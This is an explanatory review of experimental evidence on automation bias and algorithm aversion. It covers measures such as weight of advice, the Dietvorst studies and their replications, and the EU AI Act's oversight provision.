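# How robust is the experimental evidence on automation bias and algorithm aversion?

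## What the two effects are and how evidence for them is judged

Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem the automation did not flag, where a person without the automation would have done better. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human source to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first in simulated cockpits and later in medicine. Work on algorithm aversion under that name began in the 2010s, mostly with forecasts and numerical estimates. Both effects matter wherever an organisation has a person check an AI system, because that person has to reject the system's mistakes and accept its good advice.

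Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when a doctor cancels a safe drug because a program displays a false warning. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not report it, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that will harm the patient because no warning appears. These terms come from research on automated flight. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka describes both errors and suggests that aids meant to reduce human error may create new opportunities for it.

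Mosier and colleagues wrote the formal definition of automation bias that later papers repeat, including *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring. They say people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition assumes the cause is that people stop checking, which is open to doubt. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that some people make commission errors after looking at all the information they needed. It is safer to define the effect by its result, measured against people working without the automation, and to leave the cause open.

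Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Someone can be complacent without making an error if the system never fails. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably for simplicity, as earlier reviews did. A reader therefore has to check what each study recorded, whichever term is in its title.

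In the narrow sense, algorithm aversion means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, which is the behaviour the first experiments reported. In the broad sense, it means any preference for the human source, whether or not the person has seen the algorithm make a mistake. Evidence for one does not establish the other, because a person can start with no preference and drop the algorithm after one bad forecast, or dislike it from the start and warm to it after watching it work. In both senses, the behaviour counts as aversion only if the algorithm performs at least as well as the human, since a patient who prefers a good doctor to a bad program is right to do so. The opposite of the broad sense is algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when one believes it came from an algorithm than when one believes it came from a person.

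### Why the two effects are not opposites

Romeo and Conti call algorithm aversion the "counterpart" of automation bias. They treat over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) as opposite errors of trust. In this view, both errors lie on a single scale, with people trusting the machine too much or too little.

Experiments on the two effects compare different things. In a typical experiment on algorithm aversion, all participants get the same advice, but some believe that it came from a person and others that it came from an algorithm. An experiment on automation bias keeps the source the same and gives participants wrong advice in one condition and no advice in the other. A result from one design therefore doesn't show whether the other effect exists.

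A nurse who would rather ask a pharmacist than consult an equally accurate dose-checking program shows algorithm aversion. The same nurse can also make an omission error with that program. On a night shift, when there is no pharmacist, the nurse uses the program, and it raises no alert about a dangerous combination of drugs. The nurse doesn't look the combination up, but would have done so if the program had not been running.

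The same person can both over-rely and under-rely on advice, so a single scale from too little trust to too much does not fully describe reliance. Someone who accepts every recommendation only over-relies, but someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts half of it at random does both. Raising or lowering the second person's trust would reduce one error and increase the other.

The same confusion appears in attempts to classify reliance. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the eight combinations of first judgment, AI advice and final decision, each right or wrong, and assigns a likely bias to most of them. When a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and stays right, the listed bias is algorithmic aversion. But that person may just have known the answer, and it is impossible to tell without a human adviser for comparison.

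### Four measures and what each one misses

The crudest measure is a choice between sources. Participants choose whether an algorithm's forecast or a human's will determine their pay, and the researcher reports the share who picked each. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "preference", but it doesn't measure how strong the preference is, so someone who slightly prefers the human counts the same as someone who would never use the algorithm. The result also depends on who the human is. People who choose their own forecast over an algorithm's may be overconfident in their own judgment and have no particular feeling about algorithms, but that overconfidence can't explain why they would choose a stranger's forecast.

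Weight of advice is finer. It is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves, and Campagner and colleagues give the formula as:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a person guesses that 200 people visited a museum on Tuesday, sees an algorithm's estimate of 300, and settles on 240. The algorithm's estimate was 100 above the first guess and the person moved 40 toward it, so the weight of advice is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40. Staying at 200 would have given 0, and adopting 300 would have given 1.

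The weight is 0.40 whether or not the move improved the estimate. The move cut the error from 90 to 50 if 290 people came, but raised it from 10 to 50 if 190 came. Suppose that 190 came, that the algorithm is generally as accurate as a human expert, and that the same person would have given the same advice a weight of 0.60 if it had come from the expert. The person has then shown algorithm aversion by giving the algorithm's advice less weight, and has also followed wrong automated advice to a worse answer than the unaided one.

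The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person. When the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates is best, which means a weight of 0.50. The best weight is higher when an algorithm is much more accurate than the person. So a person who gives a far superior algorithm a weight of 0.40 and a human adviser 0.30 shows algorithm appreciation but still uses the algorithm too little.

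The formula also divides by zero if the first estimate equals the advice. Because it uses absolute values, a person who moves from 200 to 160, away from the advice, also scores 0.40, while a version without them gives −0.40. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula cannot give a value between 0 and 1, which is why it appears mostly in studies of numerical estimates.

Researchers mostly measure automation bias by how often people make errors when the advice is wrong. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to each prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated prescribing system. Every case contained one prescribing error. The system gave no alerts in a third of the cases, correctly flagged the error in another third, and in the rest missed the error and gave a false alert for a safe medicine.

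| Alerts from the system | Cases in which the student missed the real error | Cases in which the student left out the safe medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

These figures are evidence of automation bias because they can be compared with the row without alerts. Students who got no help missed 49.1% of the errors, so only the excess over that rate can be attributed to the wrong alerts. Not every study has such a comparison. In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates worked through simulated flights, and those with an automated monitoring aid followed on average 3.92 of its 6 wrong directives. Skitka reasoned that people can make a commission error only when they have an aid to obey, and so presented the figure as descriptive, with no control group. An error rate under wrong advice also doesn't measure how much the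 machine helps people when it is right, or how often it will be wrong in use.

Researchers can also measure stated preference by asking people whether they trust an algorithm or would use it. Such answers are easy to collect and may predict whether people adopt a tool, but what people say can differ from what they do. Skitka's participants estimated on average that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed the directives in nearly two-thirds of the cases where they were wrong and accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Campagner and colleagues therefore distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour.

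### Agreement is not yet bias

People often agree with a machine at a high rate because both are competent, not because the people defer to it. Suppose a machine is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is right. If the person never sees the machine's answers, the two will still agree in 77 cases: 76 where both are right and 1 where both are wrong.

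If the person now accepts every answer from the machine, agreement rises to 100% and the person's score rises from 80 to 95. Five of the answers are wrong, and the person alone would have got four of those right, so there are four cases of automation bias. The person also avoids 19 errors they would have made alone. Anyone who looked only at the five failures would see total over-reliance, even though accepting every answer is a sensible policy overall, at least if the four extra errors are no worse than the 19 avoided. In medicine or aviation they may well be worse.

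In Skitka's experiment, participants showed automation bias, but the aid still improved their overall performance. The aid failed to report six of 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Yet those with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events overall, against 83.68 for those without, because they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly.

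By the same calculation, the error rates in the prescribing study imply that alerts would reduce missed errors overall if they were right in more than about 41% of cases. This figure is rough because the rates come from a session in which half of the alerts were wrong, and people would probably behave differently with a system that failed one time in a thousand. It also doesn't count the safe medicines that students withheld after false alerts.

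To tell whether advice changed people's decisions or just matched them, researchers have to record what people think before they see the advice. Campagner and colleagues did this for more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners. Final decisions matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases. But the largest shift towards the AI between first and final decisions was 0.27, for X-rays, on a coefficient of agreement that equals 1 when two judges always agree. The remaining agreement existed before the practitioners saw the AI's answer.

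When a study records people's judgments before they see the advice, a pair of rates from Schemmer and colleagues is more informative than any single score. The first is how often people switch to the advice when their first judgment was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they keep their first judgment when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Recording a first judgment makes the study somewhat less realistic, because in many workplaces people see the machine's output before they have formed a view. Committing to an answer first may also make people more stubborn.

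### Reading a pooled result

Chance can greatly influence the result of an experiment with 80 or 120 participants, so researchers combine many such experiments in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of results from separate studies. This requires a common unit, called the effect size. For comparing averages, the usual effect size is the standardized mean difference (d, or g with a correction for small samples), which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. If one group gives algorithmic advice a mean weight of 0.45, another gives human advice a mean weight of 0.35, and the standard deviation is 0.25, then d = 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.40. With bell-shaped distributions, a random member of the algorithm group will have given the advice more weight than a random member of the human group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

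The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes such as errors is the risk ratio, one group's error rate divided by the other's. It is hard to interpret without knowing the control group's rate. In the prescribing study, the ratio for missed errors under wrong alerts is 77.8 ÷ 49.1, or about 1.6. Lyell and colleagues describe this as 28.7% more errors, but that figure is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is 58%. In Skitka's cockpit task, the rates were about 41% and 3%, a ratio of nearly 14. That ratio is more than eight times as large as the prescribing one, but the gap between the cockpit rates, 38 percentage points, is only about a third wider. The ratios differ so much because undergraduates watching gauges without an aid hardly ever missed one, while medical students without alerts missed half of the errors.

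The true effect also differs between studies, so their results vary more than sampling error alone would produce. This variation in true effects is called heterogeneity, and a feature of the task, people or system that accounts for some of it is called a moderator. Because of heterogeneity, a pooled average needs two intervals. Suppose a meta-analysis finds an average d of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, and the true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.30. The 95% confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty about the average, runs from about 0.10 to 0.30. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is expected to lie, runs from about −0.40 to 0.80. The average is therefore clearly above zero, although about a quarter of the true effects are below zero.

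Adding studies narrows the confidence interval but changes the prediction interval very little, because real differences between settings remain. The wider prediction interval is more relevant to someone designing a single oversight process, since the effect in that one setting, as in a new study, may differ from the average.

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. It is worst when samples are small. In an experiment with 20 people per group, the observed d must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is 0.20 and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, every published experiment of this size will overstate the effect at least threefold, and so will their average. Statistical tests for publication bias exist, but they work better in some conditions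 than in others.

The other safeguard is replication. A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea by a different procedure. The prescribing study serves as a conceptual replication of Skitka's omission finding, with medical students in place of undergraduates and drug alerts in place of cockpit prompts. Its success suggests that the effect is not limited to one piece of software. When a conceptual replication fails, however, either the original finding was false or the new procedure was unsuitable, and the failure doesn't show which, so testing the original result itself requires a direct replication.

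### Why the evidence matters for oversight

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the European Union's AI Act names. Article 14 of the Act (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include tools for sorting job applicants and for remote biometric identification. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Under point 4(b), they must also be able to keep in mind that people may rely on the system's output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

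That wording is broader than the psychological definition because it includes automatic reliance on correct output, which may be harmless. It is also narrower because it refers to output, which fits commission errors better than cases where the system produced no output and the person missed a problem. It does not mention algorithm aversion, although an overseer who needlessly overrides a good system can also do harm.

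The duty also concerns awareness. Skitka told participants that the aid could fail, and Lyell and colleagues told theirs that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check. Participants in both experiments still made the errors. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat, but they plainly were not enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

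There is still time to settle some of this, because the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Most systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

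Policymakers are likely to consult the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts, some nominated by national governments and by international organisations such as the EU and the UN. The report says that people show automation bias "in some contexts" and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It also notes that evidence from tasks with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. The older findings from aviation and monitoring include both omission and commission errors. The examples for newer systems come from medical diagnosis and from writing with a chatbot, which shifted users' opinions.

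In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues feature most prominently, 2,784 participants annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. These findings about moderators help to show when people let errors through, but they do not measure the size of automation bias, which would require a comparison with people annotating unaided. Bengio and colleagues do not give a pooled estimate in their discussion either.

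Bengio and colleagues also point to a shortage of long-term studies and of data on real use. In one of the few findings over months, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. This loss of skill is distinct from automation bias, but it complicates the measurement of that bias. If unaided performance declines, the same wrong advice lowers performance less relative to that baseline, so measured automation bias shrinks even though decisions have not improved.

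## Do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err?

The narrow sense of algorithm aversion comes from five studies that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They argued that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and so return to human forecasts that are worse. Their argument combines two claims, that people choose an algorithm less often once they have seen its results and that they judge machines more harshly than people. Readers may also infer that people who drop an algorithm stay away from it, but the five studies did not test this. The evidence that people use an algorithm less after seeing its results is much stronger than the evidence for harsher judgment or lasting avoidance.

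### The original experiments

Each study ended in a bet. Participants had to forecast real outcomes from real data, and they chose whether human forecasts or those of a statistical model would determine a cash bonus. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly varied what people saw before they chose:

- **Control:** no forecasts at all.
- **Human:** practice forecasts by the human, with the true outcome after each one.
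- **Model:** the model's forecasts and the true outcomes.
- **Model-and-human:** both sets of forecasts and the true outcomes.

In one task, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well former MBA students had done relative to their classmates, using details from the students' applications. In the other, they ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers, using five facts such as population rank and number of major airports. The model was better at both. In the MBA task, its forecasts correlated .53 with the true outcomes, compared with .16 for people's forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were .92 and .69, and people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

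| Study | Participants | Task | Human alternative to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 361, in a university laboratory | MBA students | Participant's own forecasts |
| 2 | 206, in the laboratory | MBA students | Participant's own forecasts |
| 3a | 410, online | Airline passengers | Participant's own forecast |
| 3b | 1,036, online | Airline passengers | Participant's own forecast |
| 4 | 354, in the laboratory | MBA students | Forecasts of someone from Study 1 |

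In Study 2, all participants saw how well they and the model forecast, and only the pay rule varied. People were less willing to bet on the model when the rule paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. That easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts and left their confidence in the model unchanged.

In each of the other four studies, people who had seen the model's results bet on it less often. Study 3b deserves the closest look because it is the largest and repeats Study 3a directly. Participants practised on ten states, if their condition included practice, and then bet on a single forecast. It paid $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. These are the counts from *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the public data that arrived at the published results:

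| Condition | Chose the model | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 145 of 267 | 54.3% |
| Human | 157 of 261 | 60.2% |
| Model | 111 of 253 | 43.9% |
| Model-and-human | 106 of 255 | 41.6% |

Of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform, 302 (57.2%) chose it. Of the 508 who had seen it perform, including its errors, 217 (42.7%) still chose it. Seeing the model's results therefore lowered the share who chose it by 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 21), or d = 0.32 by a standard conversion.

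Seeing their own errors made little difference to whether people bet on their own forecasts or the model's. Of those who had seen their own practice results, 51.0% bet on the model, compared with 49.2% of those who had not. Betting on themselves also cost people money, since their own forecasts earned 30 cents on average and the model's earned 49.

On average, people who had seen both sets of forecasts still had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.36 against 2.90 on a five-point scale) and expected its forecasts to be off by fewer ranks than their own (6.5 against 8.3). Yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Across the five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially after seeing the model perform.

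### How firm is the drop?

Two of the paper's footnotes qualify this result. The main text reports that even people who saw the model beat the human were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. This comparison matters because anyone who beat the model during practice had a sensible reason to bet on themselves. The difference was significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a (p = .111). In Study 3a, the result was significant with everyone included (p = .030) but not after seven people were left out. With 410 people across four conditions, that study was too small to settle the point.

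According to the other footnote, the researchers ran Study 3b because similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results. The team therefore ran more studies than the five it published, and the average of those five may be too high. But Study 3b addressed that concern well, because it was a larger direct replication with the sample size fixed in advance. Its result of 14.5 points is a better guide than the results of the smaller studies.

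In a replication published in 2021, management accounting researchers repeated the airline task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the original team had recruited for Studies 3a and 3b. Without feedback, 67% of people bet on the algorithm. After ten rounds of seeing their own results and the algorithm's, 47% did (N = 438). The experiment also tested three possible remedies, and feedback significantly reduced use of the algorithm with each one.

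In the original experiment, the same two conditions gave 54% and 42%. The difference between that drop and the one in the replication is only about as large as its standard error, which is too small to support the replicators' suggestion that algorithm aversion had grown. The share of people who chose an algorithm they had never seen perform rose more clearly.

The replication's analysis excludes 1,192 of the 3,032 participants, 865 of them because they never made the choice. People in the feedback condition had to get through ten forecasts before choosing, so they had more chances to drop out. If those who dropped out differed from those who stayed, the two groups were no longer comparable by the time they chose.

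Study 3b has a milder form of the same weakness, since 187 of the 1,223 people who passed its opening check never reached the choice. Assuming the software assigned equal numbers to each condition, the missing people would cancel the effect only if about 90% of those lost after seeing the model would have chosen it, against 10% of those lost from the other conditions, which is hard to believe. If the replication lost 39% of each group, the corresponding figures needed to cancel its effect would be about two-thirds and one-third. That split is still unlikely, but it is much less extreme.

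The replication also changed two things at once. People who got feedback had practised the task ten times, while people who got none had not practised at all, and practice alone might make people think they are good at the task. Study 3b separates the two effects. Among people who had all practised, 60.2% of those who saw only their own results chose the model, compared with 41.6% of those who also saw the model's results. Practising without seeing the model's results, if it had any effect, made people more likely to choose the model. So practice does not explain the drop, at least in this task.

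Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, object to experiments that make people choose between an algorithm and their own forecast. People have put work into their forecast and know how they arrived at it, so they may refuse to replace it with anyone else's, human or machine. This is a good reason not to conclude that the 58% who bet on themselves dislike algorithms. It is a weaker objection to the drop in people choosing the model after seeing it perform, because participants in every condition of Study 3b chose between the model and their own forecast, yet their choices differed across conditions. In Study 4, where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, people who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it.

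The finding that people use an algorithm less after feedback therefore holds up. The size of the drop is less certain because the two largest tests used the same task, marketplace and stakes (a dollar or less).

### Are people harder on machines than on people?

A drop in use does not necessarily show a double standard. Control participants in Study 3b expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. People who watched it perform were right to lower their opinion of it, but they made a mistake if they then bet on a forecaster who was even less accurate.

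Dietvorst and colleagues base their claim of a double standard largely on confidence ratings. In all four studies that varied whether participants saw the model perform, seeing it reduced their confidence in the model. Seeing the human perform reduced confidence in the human only in Study 4. But in the other three studies the human was the participant, and people already have an opinion of themselves. In Study 4, where the human was a stranger, confidence fell by about 0.4 points for the model and 0.2 for the human, a smaller gap than the claim suggests.

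Another of their measures shows expectations falling by about the same proportion for the model and for people themselves. In Study 3b, people who saw the model perform expected it to get 15 states exactly right, half of what the control group expected. People who saw only their own results expected to get 8 exactly right themselves, about half of the control group's 17.

A fairer test gives people human and algorithmic advice with the same errors and compares how much weight they give each. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared human and automated advice on forecasts. It found no general preference for the human adviser, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation that includes this experiment, also reports that people reacted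 more strongly to bad automated advice when the automated adviser had replaced a human.

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, found a similar pattern among 452 people who estimated the number of calls to a call centre. The adviser was either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", with identical estimates. Everyone did eight training rounds, so practice was equal, but only some people saw the adviser's estimates during them. In one version, the adviser's errors stayed at around 5.5%. In another, they shrank from 12% to under 5%. This is the average weight people then gave the advice in the round that counted:

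| What people had seen of the adviser | Human adviser | Algorithmic adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Steady errors | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Shrinking errors | 54.9% | 63.6% |

After steady errors, reliance on the algorithm fell by almost 35 points, while reliance on the human did not fall. But these estimates are noisy. Berger and colleagues kept values below 0 and above 1, which many researchers trim, and their standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 on a measure that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The difference between the human and the algorithm after steady errors was only marginally significant (p < .1).

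Daschner and Obermaier (2022), in *Algorithm aversion?*, expected the same result but did not find it. They had 389 people at a German university forecast product demand with advice that supposedly came from a colleague or an algorithm. The advice was more accurate than a typical participant, equally accurate, or less accurate. When it was less accurate, people reduced the weight they gave to both advisers by similar amounts. When it was equally accurate, they reduced the weight on the colleague's advice from 0.44 to 0.28 and left the weight on the algorithm's almost unchanged.

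This also counts against a popular explanation of algorithm aversion, that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and therefore punish them more for failing. Daschner and Obermaier's participants expected smaller errors from the algorithm than from the colleague, yet they forgave the algorithm even though it did not meet those expectations. Daschner and Obermaier suggest that Prahl and Van Swol's participants may have reacted more to a sudden break in a good record than to the bad advice itself.

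Leffrang, Bösch and Müller tested the effect of a sudden failure in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023). Their 87 participants managed flood defences over ten rounds, with forecasts from an "expert" or an "algorithm". The first forecast was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. After that, the weight participants gave the algorithm did not fall more than the weight they gave the expert.

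We can compare these three experiments by subtracting the change in the human's weight of advice from the change in the algorithm's. A negative difference means people penalized the algorithm more than the human. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors and confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Extra change for the algorithm | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berger and colleagues, steady errors | −0.41 | −0.76 to −0.06 |
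| Leffrang and colleagues, one large error | +0.01 | −0.26 to +0.28 |
| Daschner and Obermaier, advice better than participant | −0.06 | −0.21 to +0.09 |
| Daschner and Obermaier, advice equal to participant | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.29 |
| Daschner and Obermaier, advice worse than participant | −0.03 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

Only the top row shows a large penalty, and its interval is the widest. The one result that favours the algorithm is hardly more certain, because it is at the edge of significance and a test of whether the pattern differed across the three accuracy levels was not significant (p = .107). A penalty of about 0.1 would be consistent with every row except the fourth, and no penalty would be consistent with every row except the first.

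Experienced practitioners did not clearly favour the human either. Kotzian and colleagues gave 138 of them, mostly from business functions such as sales and accounting, two forecasts of a division's sales growth and asked what figure they would report to top management. One forecast, 4.2%, always came from a human accountant. The other, 5.9%, came from a second accountant or an algorithm, whose past record was as good as the first accountant's or better. Participants made no forecast of their own beforehand, so they had none to defend.

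When the records were equal, participants reported 4.70% on average if the second source was human and 4.66% if it was an algorithm. When the second source had the better record, the figures were 4.88% and 4.71%. None of these differences was significant, but with about 35 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. More clearly, people stayed close to the original accountant's figure whether the second source was a human or an algorithm.

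Kotzian and colleagues also conclude that people notice a human's better record but overlook an algorithm's. In their data, the better record raised the human's perceived performance at the 10% significance level, but did not significantly raise the algorithm's. This is weak support, because a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ from each other.

The most lopsided results come from asking people about hypothetical mistakes. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) had 594 people read about a college whose admissions officer or algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 applicants who would never graduate. The established method, used for ten years and standard elsewhere, was human officers in some versions and the algorithm in others.

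When humans were the established method, 55% of those who read about an officer's errors still recommended officers for the future, but only 11% of those who read about the algorithm's errors still recommended algorithms. When the algorithm was the established method, the figures were 18% for officers and 19% for algorithms. In a second scenario, about faulty loudspeakers, the result reversed, and 7% still recommended the human while 31% still recommended the algorithm.

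Part of the apparent harshness towards algorithms may therefore be harshness towards whichever method is new. Newness doesn't explain all of it, because people rated the algorithm's errors as more serious and worrying in every version, even when the algorithm was established. Tariq and colleagues also gave the established method an unfair advantage by describing it as essential to the system, which is a reason to keep it regardless of its mistakes. Nobody in either scenario had to act on the advice or lost money by rejecting it.

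People judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for an identical error, at least in written scenarios where the algorithm is newly introduced. It is unclear whether they also stop following its advice sooner. Experiments with matched advisers have produced conflicting results, and most are too small to show why.

### Does the avoidance last?

In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people chose once, so nobody could return to the model later. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had 143 German students choose 40 times. In each round, the students either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or let an algorithm predict it. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time. Intuition would be right about half the time, and each correct prediction paid 50 cents. After every round, the students learned whether the price had risen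 or fallen, how much they had earned so far, and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

In the first round, before anyone had seen the algorithm make a mistake, only 28% used it. Use averaged 25% over the first five rounds and 42% over the next five. It levelled off at about half by round 20 and averaged 51% in the last five rounds. By then the algorithm had been wrong about a dozen times. Use doubled over the session, when it should have fallen if people abandoned algorithms for good after seeing them err.

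Fatigue may explain some of that increase, since delegating is less work than predicting and the experiment had no comparison group of students who received no feedback. It also had no human adviser, so the result concerns how much people trust an algorithm relative to themselves. At the end, students still decided against the algorithm about half the time, at an expected cost of 10 cents per decision when they were guessing.

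In the airline task, feedback lowered the share of people choosing the algorithm, from 57% to 43% in the original experiment and from 67% to 47% in the replication. Among the German students, feedback raised that share from 25% to 51%. Feedback may simply correct expectations that were too high or too low, leaving about half of people choosing the algorithm. This is only a guess, because the tasks and pay differ so much, but it would explain why feedback appears to cause algorithm aversion in one experiment and reduce it in another.

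Leffrang and colleagues found a recovery as well. Between the round after the bad forecast and the tenth round, the weight people gave to advice rose by about 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert. This evidence is weak because it comes from 76 people and was significant at the 5% level only after an adjustment for initial expectations. Berger and colleagues' experiment with an algorithm whose errors shrank over time also suggests that people can recover from seeing errors. People gave the improving algorithm's advice a weight of 64%, compared with 40% for a steady one, even though the improving algorithm made larger errors on average and far larger ones at the start.

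*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes experiments from the late 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument if it came from an "expert system" than if it came from a human. They kept this preference even after seeing the system err.

There is therefore little evidence that people avoid an algorithm permanently after seeing it err. But in every experiment that found a recovery, people kept seeing how well the algorithm performed, whether or not they followed it. The German students could ignore it for ten rounds and still see how much it would have earned them. Someone at work who stops opening a forecasting tool after a week of bad forecasts no longer sees how it performs, and none of these experiments tested whether that person starts using it again.

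## Do people give more weight to advice from algorithms or from people?

People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes often give its advice more weight than the same advice from another person. When the other person is a doctor or a financial expert, they often give that person's advice more weight instead. Much of the apparent conflict between findings of algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion therefore comes from comparing algorithms with different kinds of people.

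### The adviser experiment

Psychologists usually test this with the judge-advisor system. Participants make an estimate, see some advice, and then revise their estimate. The advice is the same in both groups but is randomly labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, so any difference in how much weight the two groups give it must come from the label.

Logg and colleagues based their case for algorithm appreciation on this design. In their first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the figure 163 pounds, one pound below his real weight. One group read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from past participants' estimates. The other read that it was the average of past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

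These are the average weights of advice from that experiment and four others like it:

| Experiment | Participants | What they estimated | Algorithm label | Human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | 202 | A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | 215 | Songs' places in the next Billboard chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | 286 | How much one stranger would like another as a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 102 | The same man's weight | 0.50 | 0.35 |
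| Follow-up | 671 | A visual estimate | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The gap was between 0.10 and 0.16 each time. The standardized difference was about as large for romantic attraction (d = 0.44) as for body weight (d = 0.42), although one might expect people to trust human advice more about dating.

In the follow-up, participants knew that the algorithm had averaged 314 people's estimates and that the human adviser was picked at random from those 314. The best weight is about 0.50 for one such person's advice and close to 1 for the average. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the human, but the weight they gave it was 0.66 below the best weight, compared with 0.26 below for the human.

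Specialists predicted the opposite of the main result. Logg and colleagues recruited 119 researchers, largely through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. The researchers read the materials from the dating experiment and predicted how much weight its participants had given each source. On average, they predicted that participants would give advice from people 0.14 more weight than advice from the algorithm, but participants actually gave the algorithm's advice about 0.12 more. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

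### One's own judgment and professional judgment

Algorithm appreciation weakens when the alternative is the participant's own judgment. In their third experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues' studies but gave participants no feedback on performance. The 403 participants chose which forecast would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. The latter figure is close to the 67% in the 2021 replication by management accounting researchers.

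Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72), so the drop from 88% to 66% does not reflect a lower opinion of the algorithm. People had slightly more confidence in themselves than in a stranger, but much less than in the algorithm.

The fourth experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security. Both groups estimated the man's weight and the probability of three events. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, so their result is not evidence that experts are averse to algorithms in particular.

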